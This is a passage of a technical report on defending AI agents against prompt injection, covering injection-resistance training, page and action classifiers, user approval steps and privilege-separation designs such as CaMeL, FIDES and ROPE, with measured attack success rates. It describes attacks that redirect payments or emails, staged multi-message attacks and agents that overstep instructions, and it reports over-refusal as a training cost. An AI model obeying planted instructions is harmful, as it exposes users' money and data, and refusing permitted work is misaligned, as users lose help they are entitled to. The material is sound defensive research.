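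| AgentDojo, within 800 adaptive attempts | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| DTaP-Bench, fixed attacks on agents | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |

Meta-SecAlign stopped nearly all of the fixed AgentDojo attacks, but it was hardly better than no defence when attackers had 800 adaptive attempts. SecPO's improvement is much more convincing because it holds in all three tests, which used different attack methods from the one in training. SecPO failed in 3.3% of the 123 DTaP-Bench cases with injections in more than one place, compared with 33.3% for Meta-SecAlign. These cases resemble a session in which the agent visits several hostile pages.

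Peng and colleagues changed the feedback instead. A model under attack often does the user's task and then the attacker's, and a single score for the whole response can't separate the two. In their method, SecOPD, the frozen copy reads the clean input and scores each token of the response. A token gets positive feedback if the copy assigns it a higher probability than the trained model does, and negative feedback if it assigns a lower one. A trained attacker's success rate was 9.0% against SecOPD, compared with 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign.

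Both methods are only a few months old. SecAlign also looked nearly immune to the strongest attacks its designers tried, but a better attack appeared within a year.

### Training against a live attacker

OpenAI's IH-Challenge also supplies new attacks during training. Each exercise has a high-ranked instruction, such as a secret the model must keep, and a blank space for a lower-ranked message. An attacker model writes the message, tests it on the current version of the defending model, and revises it until it reaches a limit on attempts. The defending model then answers the final version several times. A short program checks whether each answer follows the high-ranked instruction, and reinforcement learning makes the answers that do more likely. The attacker doesn't learn, but its attacks get harder because the defending model keeps improving.

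Guo and colleagues used this loop on GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model. The trained model resisted 100% of attacks in an internal set of agent injections, up from 44%, but only 91% in a public test, up from 88%. Paid human attackers beat the original model on 36.2% of exercises and the trained model on 11.7%, even though they made more attempts per exercise against the trained model. The exercises used conflicting messages rather than hostile web pages, so the 11.7% isn't a browsing failure rate. When the researchers trained an attacker against the finished model, the attacker's success rate rose steadily.

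OpenAI uses a related loop for its Atlas browser, in which an automated attacker searches for injections and the successful ones become new training cases. The internal set that GPT-5-Mini mastered contains attacks like one OpenAI had demonstrated on Atlas.

Anthropic trains Claude for browsing by putting injections into simulated web content. Claude is rewarded when it identifies the malicious instruction and refuses to follow it, including when the text sounds official or urgent. With no added safeguards, a strong attacker succeeded in 13.8% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, 12.0% against Haiku 4.5 and 8.0% against Opus 4.5, all of which are now old models.

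Later models improved more. In the July 2026 browser test, also without safeguards, the rate fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.70% for its successor, Opus 5. But successive models differ in many ways, so these results can't show how much of the improvement came from training on injections. The GPT-5-Mini and Qwen experiments are better evidence because they compared the same model before and after training.

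### Resistance and capability

A more capable model is not necessarily more resistant to prompt injection, so developers cannot simply wait for better models. In the same July test, attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Claude Mythos 5 and 0.93% of the time against Sonnet 5, although Anthropic describes its Mythos models as more capable than Sonnet 5.

Sonnet 5 was less resistant than Mythos 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, which covers coding and other tools as well as screens. In results that Anthropic published in July, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 5.9% of the time against Sonnet 5 and 2.6% against Mythos 5. A model can evidently learn to resist one kind of attack without learning to resist another.

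More capable models sometimes resist prompt injection better. On DTaP-Bench, OpenAI's most capable GPT-5.6 model, Sol, failed 20.0% of the time, compared with 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna, the other two versions. But Sol did scarcely better than the older GPT-5.5, which failed 20.8% of the time. Qwen3.6-27B, a far smaller model, failed only 7.6% of the time after SecPO training. Qwen and GPT-5.5 ran in different agent software, which can affect the result, but the gap suggests that a small model with the right training can match or beat a much larger one.

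### Reasoning before acting

Reasoning before acting, which might help a model notice an injection, had only a small benefit in Anthropic's computer-use tests. *Prompt Injection Robustness* reports that extended thinking lowered the attack success rate from 14.4% to 12.0% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 20.0% to 17.8% for Opus 4.6. For Mythos Preview the rate rose from 0.39% to 0.43%, a difference too small to count as harm. The experiments with forged reasoning showed that attackers can also imitate a model's reasoning.

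Training a model to reason about the user's task may help more. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested such a method on AgentDojo with six adaptive attacks. On Qwen3-4B, the attacks succeeded an average of 2.92% of the time against this method and 12.5% against Meta-SecAlign. On Llama 3.1 8B, the rates were 3.75% and 5.00%.

The Llama figures may be unreliable. When *DefenseComposer* (2026) ran that model on AgentDojo with different software, no attack succeeded even without a defence, because the model could hardly use the tools and completed only 2 of 40 legitimate tasks. Training it with Meta-SecAlign didn't improve that number, so the trained model's perfect security score doesn't show that the training prevents attacks.

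### A preference is not a rule

The main objection to this training is that it makes a bad action less likely but not impossible. The remaining risk is also hard to estimate in a new setting. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards, but attempts against the same model often succeeded on a graphical interface. The Decoder notes that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

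How much training helps also depends on whether the software labels text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model trained to trust a privileged label will give more weight to any text the software puts under that label. In both the ShadowPrompt attack and the compaction experiments, software presented an attacker's text as the user's, so even a model that followed the hierarchy perfectly would have obeyed it.

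For some tasks, the probability of failure is already low enough to accept, but only where something else limits the damage, such as the agent having no access to the user's card. The risk calculated earlier for a 100-page session with Claude Fable 5.1 was 0.26%, assuming one injected page in a thousand. If the worst outcome is a hotel that costs €50 too much, the expected loss is at most 13 cents per session, which many users would accept to avoid reading 100 pages themselves. If the agent can make a €5,000 payment, the expected loss could reach €13, and the same model is much harder to justify. Anthropic itself calls a 1% attack success rate a meaningful risk for a browser agent.

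### What the training costs

A model can learn to resist attacks by refusing too much. In the 2024 experiment, training made the model worse at two tests of harmless requests that resembled attacks, such as ordinary questions about its system message. Guo and colleagues included training exercises in which a refusal counted as a failure. When they left those out, the model's average robustness rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but its score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and its helpfulness in safety tests from 77.3% to 61.3%.

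Even with those exercises, the trained GPT-5-Mini lost some quality in ordinary conversation. Its answers beat those of o1, an older OpenAI model, 66% of the time, down from 71%. Its science and mathematics scores held steady.

This training may also make a model ignore instructions the user wants it to follow. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to read a file of notices from a landlord and do what they say. A browsing agent also has to follow a site's directions for filling in a form. Wallace and colleagues cited a "click here" link to a sports score as an example of an aligned instruction, but their training treated every instruction on a web page as misaligned. They recognised this as a limitation to fix later.

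The newer methods haven't fully dealt with this problem. SecPO relies on the software to mark which text the model should trust, and its definition of the problem excludes cases where the model should follow an instruction in untrusted data because it suits the user's request. In practice, the training may do little harm to the model's usefulness. Chen and colleagues tested Qwen on 60 tasks in which the data should change what the agent does next, and it completed 71.7% of them both before and after SecPO training.

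## Can filters and approval steps catch what the model misses?

Training leaves some chance that a model will obey a planted instruction, so developers add checks around the model. In the Lisbon example, software can check the hotel review before the model reads it. It can also check the agent's next action, such as submitting a payment form, before the browser carries it out, or ask the user to approve that action first.

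### How the checks work

A text classifier scores each page, and the software flags any page that scores above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more planted instructions but raises more false alarms. Developers can use a general-purpose model as the classifier or train a small model for the job. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen et al.) describes a deployed browsing agent that uses a language model as its classifier, alongside 25 text patterns.

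In machine learning research, a probe is a classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing text. If **h** is the list of activations at one point in the model, a simple probe computes

σ(**w** · **h** + *b*)

Training sets the weights **w** and the offset *b* so that the result is close to 1 for planted instructions and 0 for ordinary text. Ye and colleagues used classifiers of this kind to study role confusion. Such a probe takes little extra compute, because the model already computes the activations. But it depends on how the model represents the text, and Ye and colleagues found that a passage's style can distort that representation.

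Anthropic calls the detectors that inspect web pages and other tool results before Claude acts on them "probes". Its descriptions don't specify whether probes read activations or text. When a probe flags a page, the software keeps the page but adds a note warning the agent to treat the content as suspect and return to the user's request.

An action classifier checks what an agent is about to do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the one in its coding agent. Harmless actions, such as searching files, run without a check. Riskier ones, including running commands and fetching web pages, go to a second model, which receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Text planted in a web page therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and a hijacked agent's explanations can't influence its decision.

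The second model first outputs a one-word decision and is instructed to err towards blocking. If the decision is to block, it evaluates the action again, this time reasoning before it answers. Anthropic calls the probes and action classifier together "auto mode". It became the default in Claude Code on most plans in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced that most Claude apps would follow. OpenAI's Codex has a permission mode called Auto-review.

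### Detecting hostile pages

In 2025, researchers from Perplexity and Purdue University released BrowseSafe, a test for prompt injection detectors. It had 14,719 web pages, about half of them hostile, and included harmless text that resembled attacks, so a detector couldn't do well by flagging every command. But the researchers wrote the injections themselves, and the pages were only HTML.

*BrowseSafe++*, its October 2026 successor, has 38,675 pairs of pages, 32,187 of them built around injections found on live websites. The pages in each pair are identical except that one contains the injection. In earlier collections, hostile and harmless pages often came from different places, so a detector could score well by learning differences in topic or layout.

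Chen and colleagues used the pairs to train two small detectors called BrowseSafe-Guard, one for text and one for screenshots. Let *f*(*x*) be the detector's score for page *x*, with *x*⁺ the attacked page and *x*⁻ its clean twin. The training minimises

*L* = ½ [−log σ(*f*(*x*⁺)) − log(1 − σ(*f*(*x*⁻)))] + λ log(1 + e^(*m* − *f*(*x*⁺) + *f*(*x*⁻)))

The part in square brackets rewards the detector for classifying each page correctly. The last part rewards it for scoring the attacked page at least *m* higher than its twin, and λ sets how much this counts. If *m* is 1 and the detector scores the attacked page 3 and its twin 2.9, the last logarithm is 1.24. If the twin scores −3 instead, the logarithm falls to 0.007. The detector can't separate the scores by recognising the site or the subject, because both pages share them.

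The table compares the text detector with general-purpose models given a standard detection prompt. The catch rates are calculated from the published accuracy and false-alarm rates, which is possible because the test has equal numbers of attacked and clean pages.

| Detector | Attacks caught, HTML | False alarms, HTML | Attacks caught, Markdown | False alarms, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.4% | 94% | 7.4% |
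| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% | 97% | 15.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 21.0% | 97% | 21.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99% | 25.3% | 98% | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 80% | 4.0% | about 77% | 3.8% |

The general-purpose models either flagged many harmless pages or missed many attacks. Claude Fable 5.1 instead refused to give an answer on 25% to 30% of pages.

BrowseSafe-Guard did better on both counts in HTML, but its false-alarm rate was more than five times as high in Markdown, a simplified text format that many agents use. Both formats contained the full injection. A detector's published rate may not apply to an agent that receives pages in another format. Given only screenshots, BrowseSafe-Guard caught about 93% of attacks and wrongly flagged 6.1% of clean pages, compared with 28% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the best general-purpose model in that test.

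These catch rates are probably too high for the open web. Automatic filters and three language models selected the live pages in the collection, so the test can't include an injection that all of them would miss. GPT-5.5 was one of the three models, which inflates its score, and BrowseSafe-Guard was trained on pages from the same collection.

*BrowseSafe++* also supports running a separate check. Chen and colleagues gave 15 models the same pages twice, once to classify and once as part of a task. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged that injection when classifying. Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7% of pages. This is far above its 2.05% in the same study's attack test, which used a different check for success. Here, another language model judged whether the agent's response or tool calls had followed the injection. A model can evidently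 recognise a planted instruction and still act on it during a task, so a second call to the same model could catch many of these failures.

### False alarms in a 500-page session

Suppose the Lisbon agent reads 500 pages with a detector that catches 95% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless pages. The detector will raise about five false alarms, each of which will interrupt the user if the software stops to ask about every flagged page. Only one session in 150 will have no false alarms.

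Hardly any of the alarms will be real, so a user who dismisses them without reading them will nearly always be right. At the earlier guess of one injected page in a thousand, the session contains an average of 0.5 injected pages, and fewer than one alarm in ten is genuine. At the rate measured in Common Crawl, 8 pages per million, about one in 1,300 is.

The measured false-alarm rates are higher than 1%. Over 500 pages, BrowseSafe-Guard would raise about 7 false alarms with HTML and 37 with Markdown, and GPT-6 Astra would raise more than 70 with either format. Ordinary pages might cause fewer, because the clean pages in the test came from sites where someone had planted an injection. At the published prices, checking 500 pages would cost about 9 cents with BrowseSafe-Guard and between $9 and $90 with the leading general-purpose models.

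A false alarm does less harm if the software only warns the model, as Anthropic's probes do, because the agent can carry on. When Anthropic's action classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. The user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

In Anthropic's tests on 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff's coding agents, the classifier's quick first decision wrongly blocked 8.5%, and adding the second check reduced that to 0.4%. But the second check also meant that the classifier missed more of the dangerous actions. The share missed rose from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user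 said as authorising the action.

Those 52 cases were mistakes by the agent, not injections. In a later test that came closer to an attack, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Apollo had kept some of the attacks secret from Anthropic, so the improvement did not come only from fitting the classifier to known attacks.

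### Anthropic's results with safeguards on

In late 2025, Anthropic tested its Chrome extension against an attacker that combined many known techniques. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time without safeguards, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The results for three other models followed the same pattern. Anthropic had improved both the classifiers and how the software responds to a detection. A buyer who knew only that the extension had a classifier could not have told the two versions apart.

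Safeguards were less effective for an agent that controlled the whole screen. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time against Opus 4.6 without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 has newer figures for coding and for controlling a screen. An automated attacker from Gray Swan made 200 attempts in each scenario, after practising on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models. All rates are per attempt, with extended thinking on.

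| Model | Coding, no probes | Coding, with probes | Computer use, no probes | Computer use, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 2.50% | 1.93% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 2.25% | 1.46% |

Probes stopped 70% to 85% of the coding attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but at most about a third of those in computer use. For Fable 5.1, two computer-use attacks succeeded in 2,800 attempts with probes and two without, too few to measure any effect. Probes may do worse in computer use because the attacks arrive in screenshots, which most of the detectors in *BrowseSafe++* also handled poorly.

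In coding, repeated attempts still often worked. With probes on, at least one attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 18 of the 40 scenarios, down from 31 without them. A stronger version of the attacker did much better.

For browsing, Anthropic compared its models with no safeguards and with auto mode, which adds the action classifier to the probes. The success rate of attacks on Fable 5.1 fell from 2.64% of attempts to zero in 110 scenarios. With auto mode, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 also had no failures, and Fable 5 had one. Anthropic didn't publish a browsing result with probes alone, so outsiders can't tell how much each layer contributed.

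Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 other scenarios ten times each in July. No attack succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But without safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's latest models had succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so auto mode had very few successful attacks to prevent. The test is better evidence about Auto-review in OpenAI's Codex. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the attack success rate fell from 19.03% with full access to 5.83% with Auto-review. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review, and the test did not include the safeguards in either company's own browser extension.

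### What zero failures in 110 scenarios can establish

The true rate of successful attacks can be above zero even when a test records none. Suppose attacks would succeed in a share *p* of all scenarios like Anthropic's. The chance of drawing 110 scenarios and seeing no successful attack is (1 − *p*)^110. This chance is 5% when *p* is 2.7%, so any higher rate would produce at least one successful attack more than 95% of the time. When *n* trials produce no successful attacks and *n* is large, the upper bound at 95% confidence is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

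The safer bound is 2.7% of scenarios. The 0.27% mentioned earlier comes from dividing 3 by all 1,100 attempts, which wrongly treats attempts in the same scenario as independent.

The result is even weaker evidence about the safeguards themselves. Without them, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in only ten scenarios and failed in the other 100, at least in that run. The safeguards stopped the attacks in all ten, but they could still fail in as many as 26% of the scenarios where the model does, since safeguards with that failure rate would stop all ten about 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05).

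Both bounds apply only to scenarios like the ones in the test. Anthropic reused attacks developed against Opus 4.7, so they were not designed to get past auto mode. More broadly, *Building Browser Agents* (2025) argues that detection lowers the odds of a successful attack without eliminating any class of attack, and that even a minimal failure rate is unacceptable for an agent with access to email or banking. By that standard, no result of this kind would be good enough, even if Anthropic tested more scenarios.

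### A safeguard that brought in a weaker model

Most of the successful browser attacks on Fable 5.1 got through because of a safeguard against a different risk. When the hacking classifier flags a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, takes over, and 20 of the 29 successful attacks were against that model.

The effect was stronger in the coding test. The hacking classifier redirected 95% of Fable 5.1's requests to Opus 4.8, and attacks succeeded in 9.77% of the redirected cases. Fable 5.1 answered only 369 requests itself, and no attack on those succeeded. The 9.26% in the table therefore reflects almost only Opus 4.8's results. Sonnet 5, which never handed over a request in this test, had a far lower rate.

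Auto mode didn't always make up for the weaker model. In the test of Fable 5, the only browser attack that got past auto mode succeeded after a handover to Opus 4.8.

Handing requests to a replacement model did no measurable harm on Gray Swan's benchmark, where attacks succeeded in 0.06% of the runs a replacement handled and 0.07% of those Fable 5.1 handled. The browser and coding tests may have given a different result because their attacks were developed on earlier Claude models, which are close relatives of Opus 4.8. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact. Until that changes, the model a user selects is not a reliable guide to how well their session resists injection.

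### Asking the user

Products differ in which actions need the user's approval. In its manual mode, Claude Code asks before it runs a command or changes a file. Among browsing agents, ChatGPT Atlas in standard mode asked before typing into a page, and Claude for Chrome asks by default before starting a preset task in the user's Gmail.

Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, and an earlier count put the figure at 93%. The high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness, since most requests are for routine commands. But many users also avoid being asked. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off, and 62% of users have either turned them off or told the software not to ask again about a type of command.

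In a more direct test, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which it never ran. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while the action classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

Testers also became less attentive during a session. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate did not change. Someone who approves 97% of requests has a little more reason after each one to expect that the next is safe. A browsing agent that asked before every click would make its 50th request well before its 500th page.

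The testers were not working on their own code, and people might guard their own money or email more carefully. The testers also judged commands rather than bookings or messages. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it was making the case for auto mode. Even so, a refusal rate as low as 5% would have to rise a great deal before approval became a dependable defence in a long session.

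Asking users fewer, more informative questions might work better. When Claude Code presents a whole plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time, though no doubt often because they want something different rather than because they see a danger. For the Lisbon booking, a question that names the hotel, the price and the payee lets the user check the booking against their request, unlike "Allow the agent to click this button?" The agent can also ask before going beyond what the task should involve, such as by accessing the private repository in LayerX's puzzle attack.

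### When the checks fail together

Two checks in a row both fail with probability

P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If a filter and an approval step each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of attacks get past both. If half of the attacks that get past the filter also get past the approval step, 5% get past both.

The experiment with the testers shows that a second check can add little. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 commands. The testers caught 6 of those, but would have caught about 16 if they had been as alert to them as to the rest. Using both checks would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The gain is small mostly because the testers rarely refused commands, but the ones that got past the classifier also seem to have been harder for people to recognise.

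Anthropic designed auto mode's two layers to fail separately. To succeed, an attack has to get past the probe and then make the agent attempt something that a classifier that has not seen the page rates as safe and in line with the user's request. This design works well when the attacker wants something the user never asked for. If the planted review tells the agent to email the user's passport details to a stranger, the classifier can block the email without having seen the review.

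The classifier works less well when the harmful action resembles the task. Suppose the user asks the agent to book the best hotel, and a page supplies a false payment address. The classifier sees the request and the attempted booking but not the page, so it can't tell where the address came from. Anthropic accepts this limitation in order to keep hostile text away from the classifier. In Path-Aligned Attribution, the audit that Liu, Han and colleagues tested on staged attacks, the auditor does read the pages.

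Some attacks avoid one or both layers. ShadowPrompt delivered the attacker's text as the user's own message, so a probe on web pages would not inspect it and an action classifier would treat it as authorisation. If a planted review only changes the agent's recommendation, there may be no action to block, which leaves the probe as the only automatic check. The user is unlikely to notice what the probe misses, because they used the agent to avoid reading the pages themselves.

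## What does privilege separation guarantee, and what does it cost?

With training, filters and approval steps, the model that reads a web page still chooses the agent's next action. Under privilege separation, a component that has read untrusted text can answer questions about it but can't choose or authorise a consequential action, such as sending an email or paying a bill. A planted instruction may still fool that component, but the component can't carry it out.

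*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) traces privilege separation to Biba's 1977 integrity model, which bars a trusted program from reading less trusted data. A web agent can't follow that rule as a single program because most of its work is reading strangers' text, so designers divide the agent into parts.

### One model plans and another reads

Willison proposed the basic division in 2023. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but it never sees a web page. A quarantined model reads the pages and has no tools. Ordinary software carries messages between the two. It stores each answer from the quarantined model in a named variable and gives the privileged model only the name.

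Suppose a user gives an agent the addresses of 50 shops and asks it to compare the price of a camera and email the result to Ana. The privileged model can request the price from each page, have the software collect the answers in a variable called "comparison", and email that variable to Ana without seeing any text from the shops. If one page contains an instruction to send the user's contacts to a stranger, the quarantined model may try to follow it but can't open the contacts or send mail.

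Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, distinguish two kinds of protection. Control-flow integrity means that untrusted text can't change which actions the agent takes, in what order or under what conditions. Data-flow security means that untrusted text can't corrupt the values those actions use. The two-model design provides only control-flow integrity, so a shop can still supply a false price. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) states formally that untrusted content can still affect a run through the values that a fixed plan computes with.

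### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, builds on the two-model design and adds checks on the values. It begins by having the privileged model write a program from the user's request alone, before the agent opens any page. For the camera task, a simplified program might be:

```
for shop in shop_list:
    page = open_page(shop)
    prices[shop] = ask_reader(page, "What does the camera cost?", type=price)
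send_email(to="ana@example.com", body=make_table(prices))
```

An ordinary software interpreter runs the program line by line. At the third line it calls the quarantined model, which reads the page and must reply with a price. The interpreter labels the reply with its source, and anything computed from the reply carries that label too. The finished table therefore carries the labels of all 50 shops, while Ana's address carries the user's label. As *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* notes, the interpreter sets these labels, not the model, so instructions on a page can't make the model mark the page's text as trusted.

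Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with a security policy. A policy for email might require the recipient's address to come from the user but allow the body to contain text from the web. If a call breaks the policy, the system can refuse it or ask the user.

CaMeL's designers reported that it completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, the test for tool-calling agents, with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. But AgentDojo's tasks suit the design. Foerster and colleagues found that CaMeL's plans for them averaged only 4.9 tool calls, because the tools return structured data and the planner can predict most of what will happen.

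### Labels without a complete plan

FIDES, a Microsoft system from the same year, also labels every value but lets the planner decide one step at a time. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use a label for integrity, either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). Combining two labels, written ⊔, gives T only if both are T. The strictest policy allows a consequential tool call only if

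ℓ₀ ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = T

where ℓ₀ is the label of the decision to make the call and ℓ₁ to ℓₙ are the labels of its arguments.

A simple agent would soon get stuck under this rule. Once it has read one shop page, its context is untrusted, and so is every decision it makes afterwards. FIDES therefore hides untrusted results in variables, as in Willison's design, but leaves trusted results visible to the planner. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), both FIDES and CaMeL keep untrusted data out of the planner's context, so the policy can permit more. For email, Costa and colleagues require the decision to send and the recipient to be trusted but let the message contain untrusted text.

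Another label records who may read a piece of data. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may receive text that draws on both. This prevents the agent from copying private data directly to the wrong person, though someone who watches the agent's tool calls might still infer something from their order.

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. With the policy checks switched off, attacks got through, so hiding text in variables was not enough on its own. The machinery for hiding and revealing data lowered task completion by 6.3% compared with a basic planner. When both had to obey the policies, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than the basic planner with GPT-4o and 16% more with o1. OpenAI has long since replaced both models.

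### ROPE: checking where a value came from

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which one model reads everything and chooses each step, but checks the details of an action just before the agent takes it.

The preparation happens once for each set of tools. Claude Opus 4.8 listed every tool that changes something or sends data out, along with the parameters through which an attacker could do harm, such as the recipient of a payment. The researchers reviewed the list. Each parameter has a default rule for where its value may come from, and there are three acceptable sources:

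- the user's request and the user's own account details
- content from a sender the user named, if the platform has authenticated that sender
- the user's own records, such as past orders

Everything else, including an ordinary web page, counts as text an attacker could have written.

When a task begins, a model called the router reads the user's request, but no web content, and adjusts the rules for it. If the user says "Send Lily a summary of the document she shared", the router adds Lily's authenticated email address to the accepted sources. As the agent works, ordinary code records the origin of each text. When the agent proposes an action, the code checks that each protected value appears in full in an accepted source, and not just as part of a longer value, so a trusted message that mentions notevil.com doesn't make evil.com acceptable. No language model takes part in this check, so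 persuasive wording has no effect on it.

Ma and colleagues prove that a value found only in attacker-writable text cannot reach a parameter protected by a source rule. The proof assumes that the platform reports senders accurately, that nobody has planted values in the user's records, and that the list of harmful parameters is complete.

They compared ROPE with 11 other defences on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 tasks in which agents often have to change their plans as they learn more. The table shows results for two of the four models tested. Attack rates are per attempt, with fixed attacks.

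| Defence | Tasks completed, GPT-4o-mini | Attacks successful, GPT-4o-mini | Tasks completed, Qwen3-235B | Attacks successful, Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 49.6% | 65.0% | 61.8% |
| ROPE | 36.7% | 0.3% | 45.0% | 0.2% |
| DRIFT | 18.3% | 3.2% | 31.7% | 7.1% |
| PFI | 15.0% | 3.4% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 14.6% | 10.0% | 17.1% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

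CaMeL was perfectly secure here but completed no tasks, which makes its security worthless. ROPE kept from 59% (with Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 84% (with GPT-4o) of the undefended agent's task completion, and a user would notice even the smaller loss.

The other defences lost more because they handle missing details badly. One user asked the agent to send his SSH keys to Alice Miller, whose address was in his inbox. DRIFT, which checks each action against a plan based on the request, refused to let the agent read the keys. PFI hides untrusted content from the planner, so the planner made up an address for Alice and mailed the keys to it. Under ROPE, the agent found the real address, which matched the one the router had approved.

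### Why staging an attack doesn't help against ROPE

Without a defence, AgentLAB's staged attacks succeeded 71.0% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, 69.8% on Qwen3-235B and 28.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. With ROPE, they never succeeded on these three models. With DRIFT, they succeeded 10.7% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 25.4% on Qwen3-235B.

An attacker can use five messages to convince an agent that a payment to a certain account is part of its task, but the account number still appears only in those messages. ROPE looks up the number and ignores the reasoning that led to it, so a more gradual argument doesn't help the attacker. By itself, a result of zero successes in about 250 cases per model is consistent with a true success rate of up to 1.2%. The proof gives a better reason to expect zero, but only for attacks that need a value from the attacker's own text.

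Under attack, agents with ROPE also completed more tasks than agents with the other defences that stopped every staged attack on a given model. Agents with ROPE completed between 40.9% and 47.2% of tasks, while those with the best of the other defences completed 31.0% on GPT-4o-mini, 35.4% on Gemini and 15.5% on Qwen.

Across AgentDojo and AgentDyn, 51 fixed attacks succeeded against ROPE, but none contradicts the proof. In 23, the agent's reply to the user recommended a hotel that an injection had promoted. These closely match the Lisbon example, and ROPE can't prevent them because the agent never calls a tool. In another 21, the agent sent harmful content to a legitimate recipient, such as a phishing link to a colleague the user had named. In the remaining seven, the user had left a sensitive detail to be filled in entirely from text that an attacker could write.

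Harmless tasks can fail for the same reason. One user asked the agent to download an electricity bill and pay it. The account number appeared only in the bill, which counts as attacker-writable, so ROPE refused the payment. A request that named the payee would have worked. Of the 96 harmless tasks that failed after ROPE refused an action, 83 were of this kind.

The results also depend on a capable router. When cheaper models served as the router, attacks on the GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded up to 5.8% of the time, because those models relaxed rules they should have kept. Forbidding any relaxation reduced the rate to zero, but the agent then completed only 15% to 18% of tasks.

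ROPE might be harder to use on the open web. Opening a web address can send data to whoever runs the site, so the researchers treated the address as a protected parameter, which by default must come from the user or a named source. An agent following that rule couldn't click a link it just found in search results unless the router lifted the restriction. The tests used simulated tools, not a browser, so they don't show how often this would happen.

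### Fifty shop pages

With its program fixed and its recipient protected, the camera task is safe from many attacks, but not from all of them.

| What a shop's page contains | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to email the user's contacts to a stranger | Blocked | No line of the program opens the contacts |
| An instruction to send the comparison to another address | Blocked | Ana's address came from the user |
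| An instruction to skip the remaining shops | Blocked | The program visits every shop on the list |
| A false price | Succeeds | It is a valid price, and the program expects one |
| A link to a fake shop, if the email includes links from pages | Succeeds | The policy allows web content in the body |

If the software works as designed, visiting more pages does not make the blocked attacks more likely to succeed. For example, 500 hostile pages are no more able to redirect the email than one. However, each extra page is another chance for the agent to encounter a false value.

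How much damage a false price does depends on the question. Suppose the camera costs about €400, but one shop claims to sell it for €99. The average over 50 shops falls by only about €6, but if Ana asks for the cheapest shop, the false price becomes the answer. Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* that if a separate model call reads each review, an attacker must control a substantial share of the reviews to skew a summary of many. That is right for an average opinion, but a single false price can change a minimum.

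The planner can reduce these risks by writing a program that uses the shop addresses the user supplied and ignores links found on the pages, so the fake link has no effect. The program can also flag any price less than half the median, which would catch €99 but miss €379.

### When the next step depends on the last page

The camera program works because the user supplied the list of shops. If the user had asked the agent to find the shops, it would have had to search, judge the results, follow promising links and perhaps discover that the camera has a newer version under another name. A program can handle such events only if its author anticipated them.

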